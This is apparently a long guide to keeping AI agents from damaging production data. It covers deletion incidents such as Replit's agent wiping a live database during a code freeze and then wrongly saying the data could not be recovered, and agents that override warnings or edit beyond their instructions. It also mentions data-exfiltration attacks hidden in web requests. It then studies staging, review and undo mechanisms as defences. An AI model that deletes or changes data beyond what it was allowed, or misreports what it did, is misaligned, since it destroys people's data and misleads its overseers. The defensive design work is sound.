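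The parties also disagree about the backups. Crane says Railway deleted them with the volume, and he quotes a warning in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. He adds that Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disasters, but he does not say which copy it used.

Before the incident, Railway waited 48 hours to carry out deletions requested through its dashboard but carried out those requested through its API immediately. It now waits 48 hours in both cases and delays the deletion of backups. The delay protects data no matter which token an agent has found, as long as somebody notices in time. It does not help if the agent overwrites records instead of deleting the volume.

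Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as one sent by text message. Madden observes that agents often override warnings that get in the way of their goal, so an ordinary warning is weaker protection. Crane also argues that a backup stored with the original is only a snapshot. For more protection, a team can keep backups in a separate account and let the production credential add new backups but not delete old ones.

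### Other reported deletions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when Lemkin had prohibited changes. SaaStr explains that the app used a single database for both development and production, which Lemkin's team had not realised. The agent then said the data could not be recovered, but SaaStr got it back.

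Both parties confirm the deletion. SFist (2025) reproduces a post in which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, says the agent deleted production data while working in development and calls this "unacceptable". Other details have weaker support. SaaStr alone reports that it gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. The count of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies appears in the agent's admission, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

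Replit responded by giving apps separate development and production databases, at first in beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. It also promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Customers can now restore production to an earlier moment, with seven days of history on one of the paid plans, according to Replit's *Data recovery*. Some older apps still shared databases, because copying an app on the previous system also copied its database address. Replit shut down those shared databases on 8 June 2026.

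The Claude Opus 5 case of July 2026 also began with access to production. A developer connected the agent directly to the live database of a personal website and let it repair the database's structure. Older versions of Prisma plan such repairs using a shadow database, a disposable copy that is wiped at the start of each run. The agent entered the live database's address as the shadow database, and Prisma wiped all 22 tables.

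Antipov lists nearly 130 records about software tools among the losses, along with users and reviews. Prisma then began to rebuild the tables from outdated files, but two tables were not restored because the files did not mention them. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) adds that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Both accounts rely on that developer's Reddit post.

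A database account without permission to delete tables would have prevented this loss. Prisma 8 also removes the cause by comparing two versions of the planned structure without using a shadow database. It runs a migration only if the database is at the expected starting version. Madden is describing his own company's product. These checks do not apply to an agent that bypasses Prisma and sends commands directly to the database.

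In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, anonymous sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season. The raw footage survived, but the backup system had failed.

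TV4 disputes the agent's role. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4 first said it knew nothing about an AI agent, then that no agent had acted independently, and finally that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff and "not AI". Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. The claim about the agent relies on Aftonbladet's sources, and TV4 has not published the details of the investigation behind its denial. The case is therefore not good evidence about AI agents, although separate backups would have helped regardless of who or what deleted the files.

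### Checking that the boundary holds

SaaStr mistakenly believed it had a separate development database. In 2026, AI laboratories also found that some of their test environments were less isolated than they had thought.

Replit tells users to check which database their app uses by looking for a recently created record in the production database, comparing the server address there with the one in the app's settings, and searching the app's stored secrets for connections to other databases. Replit's agent can also read those secrets. Replit's protection covers the production database that Replit manages, so if a user has stored a password for a live database hosted by another company, the agent may be able to write to it.

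The shop can test its boundary by starting a sandbox exactly as the agent would receive it and trying to connect to production from inside. It should try every credential it finds there, and repeat the test whenever somebody adds a tool or changes the network rules. For credentials that are supposed to be read-only, it should also check the permissions in the database itself, since a successful read does not show whether a write would fail.

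## Draft records and change proposals

An agent that cannot write to production needs another way to hand over its work. Code edits already have one, since they wait in a pull request until somebody merges them. But a database runs a command as soon as it arrives, and Bytebase, which sells software for reviewing database changes, argues that teams therefore have to add the waiting stage themselves. Some tools that set up servers print a plan before they apply it, but for customer records, orders and web pages, the team has to decide what form the agent's proposals take and what each one contains.

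### What a proposal contains

"I have corrected the customer's address" is not a usable proposal, because a reviewer can't check it and a program can't apply it. For the shop's address correction, the agent should leave something like this:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Customer 4412, street | Tells the promotion program what to change, so that it can refuse anything else |
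| Before and after values | 12 Mill Lane; 7 Station Road | Show the reviewer the exact edit |
| Base version | Version 17 of the record | Reveals whether anyone has changed the record since the agent read it |
| Reason | The customer's email | Lets the reviewer check that somebody asked for this |
| Test evidence | The delivery system accepted the address on a copy of version 17 | Shows what the agent tested, and on which data |
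| Expected effects | New parcels go to Station Road; one already packed does not | Gives whoever checks production afterwards something to compare it with |
| Way back | Restore Mill Lane, unless someone has edited the street again | Prepares the undo before anyone needs it |
| Expiry | Seven days | Stops somebody from approving a forgotten proposal |

The before value also makes it possible to undo a change. According to *Session extension*, a guide to a change-recording feature of the database SQLite, a change set stores each row's values before and after an edit, so a program can detect conflicts and reverse the edit. A patch set leaves out the old values to save space, so a program can detect fewer conflicts and can't reverse the edit.

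The target field can limit the agent as well as inform the reviewer. *A Building as a Repository* (2026) covers agents that edit digital models of buildings. Each proposal lists the parts and fields it may change, and the software checks that the edits stay within them. A check like this would have stopped the agent that tidied 900 postcodes, provided the shop took the scope from the customer's request instead of letting the agent choose it.

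*Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) adds a list of unresolved claims. The shop's agent might use this list to report that it could not confirm who sent the email, which a list of passed tests would not show. The paper also keeps the human reviewer's decision in a separate record from the agent's proposal.

An expiry date works only if the promotion program checks it. In one test by Zheng and colleagues, the approval for a new access role expired after the agent read it. A guard that checked a fixed list of conditions still granted the role in all 20 trials, because expiry was not on the list.

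### Pull requests and draft records

With a pull request, the agent edits files on its own branch, saves the edits as commits and asks to merge them. The hosting service shows the differences from the point where the branch began, runs the automated tests and collects comments. When a reviewer approves, somebody merges the branch. Version control automatically records the target, the before and after values and the base version, so the agent mainly supplies the reason. This works for anything kept as text files, including server settings. The shop's customer records, however, are in a database that clerks edit all day. A database branch can hold changes to them, but few business applications have a screen for reviewing such a branch.

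An agent creates a draft record by saving a new entry with the status "draft", which a reviewer then opens in the application's usual form. Approval changes the status to "approved", and other programs then act on the entry. Both the agent and the reviewer can use the application's existing forms and validation rules. Draft records suit additions, such as a new product or a refund request. They are awkward for edits because a single row cannot hold both the current street address and the proposed one, so the application has to save a second row that points to the original and copy the values across on approval. A proposed deletion also needs a special row, since there is no new record to mark as a draft.

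### A separate table of changes

The agent's edits can also go into a table of their own, while the agent sees them as if they were live. Roy and Hölzel (2026), in *Copy-on-Write Scoring*, do this in the database PostgreSQL. For the shop's customer table, the design works like this:

1. An installation program renames the live table from "customers" to "customers_base".
2. It creates an empty table called "customers_changes", with the same columns plus four more: the agent's session, the operation, the time and whether the agent deleted the row.
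3. It creates a view called "customers". A view is a stored query that programs can read like a table. Because it has the old name, the application's existing queries still work.
4. Each of the agent's requests carries a session number. When the agent corrects a street, a trigger (a procedure that the database runs automatically) intercepts the write. It copies the customer's row into the changes table and edits the copy.
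5. When the agent reads the customer again, the view returns the edited copy. A clerk who opens the same customer gets the row from the base table, with the old street.

An agent that prints a label later in the same session therefore gets the new address.

Roy and Hölzel built this to evaluate agents. Each task is first carried out in one session to provide the correct answer, then an agent attempts it in another, and a program compares the rows changed in each. They ran 20 tasks in Plane, an open-source project management application. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made many edits outside its instructions, including 47 extra rows in one task and 44 in another. GPT-4.1 produced only 16% of the rows the tasks required, partly because a task was a "work item" in Plane's tools but an "issue" in the instructions. Of the rows it did write, 92% were correct. A changes table shows extra edits but not missing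 ones, so a reviewer also needs the original request.

Their version of Plane has commands to commit or discard a session's writes, and they mention that this could protect live systems from unintended edits. But their experiments only score sessions, and the shop would need a more careful promotion step. That step should close the session before review so that the agent can't add rows after approval. It should also keep only the final result of repeated edits to a row, and apply all the rows in a single transaction.

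It also needs a base version, which none of the four added columns records. The changes table holds a copy of the customer's whole row, so if a clerk updates the phone number while the proposal is waiting, copying that row back would add the new street but also restore the old number. The promotion program should compare versions first and write only the fields the agent changed.

This design also isolates the agent less than a separate database does. Plane's developers must list the tables the mechanism leaves out, and an agent's write to one of those tables would go straight to production. The same could happen if a request arrived without its session number. The shop should add the session number in a program that the agent can't alter, and keep the database password away from the agent.

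### Proposals in Pimcore

Pimcore is a platform for managing product data, images and web pages. Its *HITL Proposals* describes a finished system in which an agent can propose new or changed product records, web pages, image descriptions, tags and page templates, as well as changes to the structure of the data.

Administrators decide whether an agent may change product records directly when they choose which tools to give it. One group of tools only proposes changes, while another makes them immediately. An agent with only the first group cannot use its tools to write product data without approval. The exact contents of each group matter, because the tool for creating product records directly used to be in the group that now contains only proposal tools.

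When the agent proposes an edit, Pimcore validates it without saving it to the product, stores the result on the server and returns only an ID number to the model. The reviewer's screen loads the stored edit and shows the current value beside the proposed one. Pimcore keeps the model out of this step because models sometimes drop or invent fields when they copy long data. The program therefore applies the edit the reviewer approved, even if the model describes it wrongly in the chat.

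The reviewer can approve the proposal, reject it or ask for a refinement. On approval, Pimcore checks the user's permissions again and compares the record's modification date with the one it stored earlier. If the agent has replaced the proposal, approval from the change request's page fails, so nobody approves a version they have not seen. Unattended agents can run under a service account, and Pimcore sends their proposals to named people because the account cannot approve its own proposals.

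Several related edits can form one proposal, which the reviewer accepts or rejects as a whole. But an approved proposal may be only partly applied, because Pimcore can't undo changes to data structures, which rewrite program files and database tables. If a step fails after such a change, Pimcore marks the proposal as partially applied, lists what is live and offers to have the agent propose the rest.

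### How drafts leak

A draft should have no effect until somebody approves it. Suppose the shop's agent saves a draft order in the live orders table with the status "draft". Every other program that uses the table has to check the status, and some may not:

- A trigger reduces the stock count whenever a row appears.
- The email program sends the customer a confirmation.
- The search index copies the order, and a clerk who finds it there packs the goods.
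- The sales report adds the order to the day's revenue.
- A purchasing agent sees higher demand and orders more from the supplier.

The shop could correct all five, but a new program may have the same fault. Keeping drafts in a separate table is safer, because a program with no code for handling drafts won't read them. If the drafts have to stay where they are, the shop can rename the table and give its old name to a view that shows only approved orders.

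Separate storage prevents these leaks by keeping live triggers from running, but it also hides what those triggers would do. Many databases can delete a customer's orders automatically when someone deletes the customer. Roy and Hölzel leave such chains of triggers to future work, so a reviewer of their changes table might see one deleted customer but not the 40 orders that would be deleted too. SQLite's change-recording feature does include edits made by triggers. Pimcore warns that its checks on a group of new product records do not cover custom code that runs on saving, or values that must be unique. Problems with either appear only after approval, when some of the records may already exist.

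Drafts can also reserve things that other people need. If a draft order reserves the last lamp in stock, customers can't buy it while the proposal awaits approval. Without a reservation, the lamp may sell before a clerk approves the order. A short reservation that ends when the proposal expires is a reasonable compromise. Order numbers are easier to handle because the shop can assign them at promotion, so rejected drafts leave no gaps. Pimcore reserves nothing for a proposed web page. If someone else takes the page's address first, approval fails and the proposal stays open.

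Pimcore also hides most proposals from everyone, including administrators, except the user who started the chat. Two employees' agents can therefore prepare competing edits to the same product without either employee knowing, and Pimcore detects the conflict only when it compares modification dates at approval.

### The base-version check

Suppose customer 4412 has moved house and changed phone numbers. One agent handles an email about the address, and another handles a chat about the new number. Both read version 17 of the customer's record, and each prepares a complete new copy.

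1. The shop promotes the address proposal. The program tells the database to write the record only if it is still at version 17. It is, so the street changes and the record becomes version 18.
2. The program tries to promote the phone proposal on the same condition. The record is now at version 18, so the database writes nothing.
3. The second agent reads version 18, puts the new phone number into it, repeats its tests and submits a new proposal. Programmers call this rebasing.

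Without the check, step 2 would have written a record with the new phone number and the old street. The address correction would have disappeared without an error message.

The comparison and the write have to be one operation. Zheng and colleagues tested a program that compared first and wrote afterwards, and timed another change to land in between. The program missed every harmful change, so it made an unsafe write in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as a program with no check. When changes arrived at random times, the rate was at most 0.2%, because the gap between the comparison and the write is short. A single conditional command leaves no gap, and it was also faster in the tests with timed changes.

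The version number should come from the program that served the data, because models copy it unreliably. Phi-4-mini, a small model, miscopied the number in 43.7% of its proposals. If it reads version 17 but writes 18, and a harmful change has just moved the record to 18, the version check passes. This let through unsafe writes in 14.7% of Phi-4-mini's cases and 4.9% across three models. When the program kept the number, no unsafe writes got through in the same cases.

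A strict version check also blocks many harmless changes. It blocked the change in 80% of the cases where another program had altered something irrelevant, while a guard that tested only the conditions for the action blocked none. But the condition guard missed all five hazards its conditions didn't cover, and the version check caught three of them. The version check is the better default for a proposal that waits hours for a reviewer, because blocking it needlessly only means another round of testing. A condition guard makes more sense for records that change every few seconds, such as stock levels.

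Both guards missed the two hazards that arose in other tables. In one hazard, the agent deleted a file just after another program had begun to rely on it. Making the delete command search for references to the file did not help when the two operations overlapped, and the deletion went wrong in all 100 trials. The failures stopped when both programs had to lock the file's record first.

An agent can also act on outdated information from a record that it never edits. *CoAgent* (2026) describes one agent that repairs services running a faulty software image while another sets up a trial copy of one of those services. The second agent reads the image's name before the repair, and the first looks for faulty services before the trial copy exists, so the trial copy ends up with the faulty image even though neither agent overwrote the other's work. To catch this, the proposal has to record the version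 of everything the agent relied on. The system in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* does this for files. Before accepting a write, it compares the version of every file the agent has read with the current version.

Locking records before the agent reads them would avoid such conflicts, and *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends it where repeating the model's work is worse than making other agents wait. But if a change has to wait for human review, a lock could keep clerks out of a customer's record overnight. *CoAgent* instead proposes letting the model judge whether a change affects its plan. That could save work, but the program should still make the final decision to refuse an agent's change, given how agents react to being blocked.

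Zheng and colleagues blocked agents in situations where no retry was safe. When told only that the version had changed, and given possibly outdated data, the agents retried in 48.2% of cases. They retried in 26.6% when given current data, and in 1.6% when the message also named the failed condition and its actual value. The models were small, but these details are easy to add. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* sends the refused agent the file's current content and a list of what changed, then briefly reserves the file for it so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

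### Merging concurrent proposals

Rebasing by hand is tedious when many agents work at once. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) and found that 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent-written one in the same project. They then tried merging 716 pairs of these overlapping pull requests. The edits conflicted in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of pairs from different products. In many of the conflicting files, one agent had deleted what the other had edited, or both had created a file with the same name.

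Version control combines the rest with a three-way merge like the one Git4Data uses for database rows, but most tools compare only the text of each line, not its meaning. *MergirafSemi* (2026) shows that two programmers get a conflict when they add unrelated functions at the same place in a file, while edits that do interfere can merge without a conflict.

*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a system that can test an agent's changes together with other people's edits before they reach the user's files. Each agent works in its own copy of the project, and the system keeps a snapshot of the starting files. When the agent finishes, the system compares the snapshot, the user's current version and the agent's version of each changed file. It merges other people's separate edits into the agent's copy and can run a test command there. If the test fails, or two edits change the same lines in incompatible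 ways, the system rejects the whole set of changes and leaves the user's files as they are.

Zhao had three agents edit different functions in one file. When they wrote directly to a shared file, only the last agent's work survived, but Aegis OS kept all three edits and the program passed its tests. In ten further trials, two agents changed the same line, and Aegis OS detected every conflict.

Another ten trials show why the test is necessary. In each, one agent renamed a function at the top of the file from "calc_fee" to "calc_service_fee", while another added a line at the bottom that used the old name. The edits were far apart, so the text merge accepted them every time and produced a program that could not run. The test command, which ran the compiler, caught the error in all ten trials. The trials repeat one small example that Zhao designed, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't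 measure how often it would help.

Two agents' changes can compile together and still give wrong results, because a compiler detects errors such as missing names but not wrong prices. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example in which one agent speeds up a shop by caching recently used prices, and changes the existing update function to clear a price from the cache when it changes. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices directly in the database, without clearing the cache. The merged program compiles, but if a customer looks up an item at 100 and the shop then cuts its price to 80 with the new function, the next lookup still returns 100. To catch the fault, a test has to look up the price, run the bulk update and look up the price again.

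How often this happens is unclear. Xia and colleagues used code from Django, a toolkit for building websites, to build tasks in which one edit changed a function that the other edit relied on. The combined edits failed in 105 of 108 runs. But when agents redid pairs of tasks from Django's history, only one of 834 runs failed in this way. Xia and colleagues suggest that the original developers had already made those changes compatible, and they caution that neither figure is an estimate of the everyday rate. Telling the agent exactly what the other edit had changed fixed 82% of the runs on the constructed tasks, so agents that share a project should see one another's finished proposals.

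Zhao estimates that testing a merge with a quick compiler check takes up to a few hundred milliseconds, while running a full set of tests on a large project can take minutes. Production may change again during the tests, so the promotion program should go ahead only if production is still at the version that the agent merged with and tested. In a busy project, agents might have to repeat the tests several times, so it may be quicker to queue approved proposals and merge, test and promote them one at a time.

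## Messages, payments and other effects that cannot be rolled back

Copies and drafts protect data that the shop controls, but some of an agent's actions affect people and companies outside it. Suppose the agent refunds £40 for a broken lamp to the wrong customer and emails them about it before a clerk notices the mistake. Restoring last night's snapshot resets the shop's database, but the money is still in the customer's bank account and the email is still in their inbox, because the snapshot doesn't cover the bank's or the mail provider's systems.

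Restoring the snapshot also deletes the shop's own record of the refund, so an agent that continues from that point finds the refund still due and may pay it again.

Deleting an email is easier to undo than sending one. Patil and colleagues explain that a program can save a copy of a message before deleting it from the user's mailbox, but nobody can unsend an email once a short time has passed.

### Which effects can be undone

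Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five reversibility classes. The examples here apply their definitions to the shop:

| Class | Definition | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Looking up an order | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Editing a private note after saving the old text | Act, then notify |
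| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Booking a courier who charges a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a colleague's access | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Emailing one customer's address to another | Never act without approval |

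An action with several effects takes the highest class of any of them, and an unknown tool counts as R4. The classes do not measure severity, since an action the shop can compensate for may still do serious harm before the shop does so.

Under R1, the address correction is restorable only if the shop has the complete earlier record, the agent already has permission to write it back, and nobody outside the shop has seen or acted on the new address. If a courier has already collected a parcel with the new address on it, restoring the record is not enough.

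For the same reason, Waghmare and Sufi place a message to outsiders in R4 even if the sender can delete it afterwards. They are less strict about notifications that a system sends as a by-product. If saving a customer's new address triggers an email to the customer, they classify the action by whether the shop can restore the old address. They admit that this boundary needs clearer guidance, and it would be safer for the shop to treat the email as a separate effect.

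Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools available to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Of the 203 tools that can change something, they put 115 in R4 and only 18 in R2. The labels are drafts written with AI assistance.

Waghmare and Sufi's tests of their labels are weak. The software chose the expected class in all 738 checks, but they derived the expected answers from the same rules the software uses. Sufi also reviewed 150 labels and gave 148 ratings, mostly by approving an AI's proposals in batches. Of these ratings, 75 matched the draft label, 67 were higher and six were lower. The review was not independent, and it doesn't show whether the labels are too lenient or the definitions too vague.

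The recovery experiments are more informative because they tested undoing real actions. In one, an agent edited a text file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file erased the other writer's work in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge removed only the agent's edit, but left the file unchanged when both edits were on the same line. In another experiment, an agent created a database table and somebody else added a row. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its starting state but destroyed the new row. An undo therefore has to remove the mistake while preserving later work.

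The same action can also belong in different classes in different programs. In the experiment, reopening a closed browser tab recovered an unsaved draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost a draft written in a rich text editor.

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see when their software would have required approval. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their software would have required approval for all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that requires approval for every write would have covered 18. The other 11 were requests for web pages, which look like reads but can carry stolen data in their addresses. The software therefore treats outgoing requests as R4 once the agent has read any data, unless the destination is on an approved list. In harmless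 runs, this added only nine approvals to the simpler rule's 1,895, but it also meant that the classes did not reduce the number of approvals.

### Holding outside effects in an outbox

Cordon, the system by Chen and colleagues, keeps an agent's edits in a shadow copy and its messages in an outbox until the task is finished. It records which results went into each action, which is less crude than treating every outgoing request after a read as suspicious, whether or not the request uses what the agent read. Each outbox entry lists the message's destination, content and approval status, along with the results that went into it. Before it commits the task, Cordon checks these entries together with the file edits, the agent's permissions and the links between them.

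Chen and colleagues write the condition for committing a task T as:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Here ⇒ means "only if" and ∧ means "and". Cₜ stands for the constraints at time t, which are the user's current wishes, the agent's permissions and the system's policy. E is the set of outside effects, W the local writes and D the local deletions. Cordon may commit a task only if the task satisfies the current constraints, every outside effect is still in the outbox and Cordon can still reverse the local changes. No check can stop a message that has already gone out, and aborting a task after an irreversible deletion would leave the files half-changed.

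The links between results and actions matter most in Chen and colleagues' example of the agent that summarises a log containing a secret key for a chat channel. Cordon records the following:

| The agent's step | Cordon's record |
|---|---|
| Reads the log | A result that contains a secret |
| Summarises the failures | A new result derived from the log |
| Writes a note on how to fix the fault | A staged file in the shadow copy |
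| Prepares a chat message for the team on call | An outbox entry derived from the summary |

During its check, Cordon finds a path from the log through the summary to the chat channel. One of its rules forbids any path from a secret to an outside destination that nobody has authorised to receive it, so Cordon blocks the message before it leaves the outbox.

A filter that searches outgoing messages for the key would catch an exact copy but could miss a key that the agent had encoded or split up. Cordon follows the path the data takes, so it does not depend on the wording. However, a harmless summary that leaves out the key takes the same path, so Cordon would block that too unless somebody had authorised the channel. The check also depends on Cordon recognising that the log contains a secret.

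An unprotected agent committed the harmful effect in all 45 of Chen and colleagues' risky workflows. Cordon stopped all 45, while the adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26. In one workflow, a routine-looking helper command secretly added data to a file that controls remote logins. In another, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted more files than the policy allowed. Cordon could detect both because it had access to the resulting file changes as well as the command.

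Chen and colleagues built both the workflows and the adapted defences. They created the workflows by pairing each of nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk that a task-level check should detect, so a perfect score on them was likely. The 14 successes are a total across the nine kinds of defence, each tested on five workflows, so they don't show what several defences would achieve together.

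The time Cordon adds depends on how often people have to approve an action. When people approved every risky action, the average task took 31.35 seconds, compared with 25.55 seconds without Cordon. When they rejected every risky action, the average fell to 23.64 seconds because unsafe runs ended early. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents scored about the same with and without Cordon.

Cordon's commit is all-or-nothing only for local files. If the outbox holds two emails, the server may accept one and reject the other, and Cordon can't recall the accepted one. After a crash, Cordon holds unsent effects. It resends a dispatched effect only if there is evidence that the earlier attempt did not complete, and otherwise leaves the case for audit or compensation. These protections don't cover plugins whose effects Cordon can't observe.

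An outbox also helps little when the agent needs an answer from outside before it can continue. If the shop's agent has to quote a courier's booking number in the customer's email, it can't finish the email while the booking waits in the outbox. The shop could split the task and have a person approve the booking before the agent writes the email.

### Acting first and relying on undo

GoEX, the act-first system by Patil and colleagues, pairs each action with an undo action. Developers can supply the pairs in advance, or a language model can write the undo when it proposes the action. GoEX then records whether the undo worked and uses that record next time. Patil and colleagues say this lets the model "be wrong at most once". One wrong undo may be acceptable for a test file but could be expensive for a large payment.

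For databases and files, GoEX can test an action and its undo beforehand. To avoid copying a whole database, it has the model create a tiny one in a container, runs the action and then the undo there, and checks that the data matches the original. The tiny database may be too simple to reveal a fault. Suppose the agent marks every order as cancelled and its undo marks every order as pending. The test passes if all the test orders were pending, but in the live database the undo would also mark orders that had already shipped as pending.

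GoEX has a more reliable alternative for databases. It leaves the transaction open until the user accepts the result or rolls it back. The change does not take effect for anyone else until the user accepts it, so GoEX's strongest form of undo is a way of staging the change.

When an action cannot be undone, GoEX searches the user's request for the names of services and gives the agent credentials only for those it finds. A request to send a Slack message therefore gives the agent access to Slack but not to the user's bank. The agent can still send the wrong message on Slack. Patil and colleagues mention deleting a Slack message as an example of undo, whereas Waghmare and Sufi would count the message as irreversible if it was meant for people outside the company.

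Patil and colleagues acknowledge that their preference for checking results is partly philosophical. They say it is better to taste a cake than to check its recipe, but that for an audit report it may be better to check the process. They do not report how often the undo actions work. Their argument suits private files, where a wrong result harms nobody while the user inspects it, but it applies less well to a payment or an email, which somebody else has already received by then.

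One proposal is for outside services to offer dry runs, which show what a request would do without carrying it out. A payment service could return the recipient, the amount and the fee, and a clerk could check these before any money moved. Some cloud services already offer dry runs that test whether a request would succeed.

### Compensation and sagas

Once an outside effect has happened, compensation may be the only remedy left. In 1987, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a systematic form of compensation, which they called a saga. A saga divides a long task into steps that each take effect immediately and pairs each step with a compensating action. If a later step fails, a program runs the compensating actions in reverse order.

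Suppose the shop's agent arranges an express replacement for the broken lamp:

| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| Reserve a new lamp | Release the lamp |
| Charge the customer £10 for express delivery | Refund £10 |
| Book a courier | Cancel the booking and pay the fee |
| Email the delivery time | Send a correction |

If the courier cancels after the agent has sent the email, the program sends a correction, closes the booking, refunds £10 and releases the lamp. The customer has still read the wrong delivery time, and their bank statement shows both a charge and a refund. Compensating actions like these can also fail, for example if the customer has closed the account the refund should go to. Because a compensating action may itself be a payment or a message, the shop should decide beforehand which ones a program may run without asking.

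*SagaLLM* (2025) adapts sagas to groups of language-model agents. It uses a graph to record which operations depend on which others, and under what conditions. In the lamp example, the delivery time in the email depends on the courier booking, so cancelling the booking means the email needs a correction. The lamp reservation does not depend on the courier, so the shop could keep it while finding another courier.

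*SagaLLM* also stores details that a model may lose during a long session, such as the reasons for a decision and the information needed for a compensating action. To refund the £10, for instance, the program needs the reference number of the original payment. If that number were only in the model's conversation, the model might no longer have it when something went wrong.

### Inspecting the way back beforehand

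Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) object in *POLAR* that people can audit *SagaLLM*'s recovery path only after the agent has acted. They make the same objection to STRATUS, which undoes actions by working back through a record of them. However, they also report that *SagaLLM* writes its compensating actions when it builds the workflow. A program could therefore show those actions to a reviewer before anything runs. The objection applies to what these systems show people and does not rule out sagas.

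POLAR looks for a way to undo a tool call's effects before it allows the call. An expert first writes down how each tool's effects can be undone and gives each entry a weight between 0 and 1 for confidence in it. An exact inverse scores the full weight. An inverse that depends on a condition, such as a time limit, scores the full weight if the condition holds and zero otherwise. A compensating action loses part of its score for whatever it can't restore. Using up something irreplaceable or affecting an outside party scores zero.

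POLAR then works backwards through the proposed calls, looks for an inverse for each and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step. Suppose the agent wants to book a courier and text the customer. The expert has given the cancellation a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 for the fee, so the booking scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The text message scores zero, so the sequence does too. POLAR refuses any sequence that scores below 0.80, so it refuses this one and reports the text message as the reason.

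Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer-service tasks in three fields with six models. Average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of field and model. In the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. In the retail tasks, the score of the strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 0.383 to 0.173. The scores measure completed tasks, so they do not show how much harm POLAR prevented.

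A gate that blocks every action without a good enough undo also blocks ones the customer asked for, and many useful retail actions are hard to reverse. POLAR doesn't simulate the state after the action, and Kang and colleagues call the way back a hypothesis rather than proof that recovery will work. The method would be more useful for filling in the "way back" field of a proposal than as a gate. A clerk could then see that the text message has no undo and decide whether to send it anyway.

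### Duplicate effects

A payment service can carry out a refund and then lose its connection before the agent receives the answer. The agent receives only an error, so it can't tell whether the refund went through. If it tries again, the customer may be paid twice. If it doesn't, and the original request never arrived, the customer gets nothing.

An idempotency key is a unique label that lets a service recognise a repeated request:

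1. The shop's program gives the £40 refund a key, such as "proposal-318-refund", and sends it with the request.
2. The payment service pays the refund and stores the key with its answer.
3. The answer gets lost, so the program sends the request again with the same key.
4. The service finds the key and returns the stored answer without paying again.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) examines when an agent can avoid duplicates without such a key. The strongest models check whether the refund went through before they retry, if they have a way to look it up. But if the original request is still on its way, the agent finds no refund and sends another request, and then both arrive. Better reasoning cannot prevent the duplicate, because the information the agent needs does not exist yet when it checks.

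*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) summarises that study's finding that leading models caused duplicates in 56–74% of trials when a request was still on its way or the network delivered it twice. Offering a key on every write lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* adds that agents rarely report the duplicates they cause, so the shop should compare its payments with the service's records instead of relying on the agent's report.

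Keys helped much less in *UndoBench* (2026), where simple retries produced duplicates in 53.33% of trials and a method based on idempotency still produced them in 45.42%. Agents completed 83.54% of the benchmark's tasks when nothing went wrong, but recovered in only 39.03% of trials with deliberate faults. The two benchmarks use different tools and faults, so their results do not show why the benefit differs.

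Keys can fail in a way specific to language models. Ordinary programs resend exactly the same request, but as Wang and colleagues point out, a model writes the request again and may change it. Suppose an agent first asks for "£40 refund, broken lamp" and then for "refund of £40.00 for damaged lamp". If the program calculates the key from the request's text, the keys will differ and the payment service will treat the second request as new. The same happens if the model invents a new key for each attempt.

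If the key was stored in the sandbox, restoring a snapshot deletes it, and the agent starts again with a new one. Wang and colleagues cite a security analysis of five agent frameworks that demonstrated a double payment after a rollback. The shop should therefore create one key for each approved payment and store it outside the snapshot, where the model can't change it.

*ACRFence* (2026) describes a system for tools without such keys. It sits between the agent and its tools and keeps a log of irreversible actions that survives a restore. When a restored agent makes a tool call, a second language model compares it with the logged one, ignoring details such as timestamps and looking at what matters, such as the amount and the recipient. There are three possible outcomes:

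- If the call means the same as the old one, the system returns the old answer and does not run it again.
- If the call means something different, such as a refund to another customer, the system blocks it and shows the agent the earlier action. The agent can go ahead only by explicitly starting a new branch.
- If the call reuses a credential that the agent has already spent, the system informs the agent before the call goes out.

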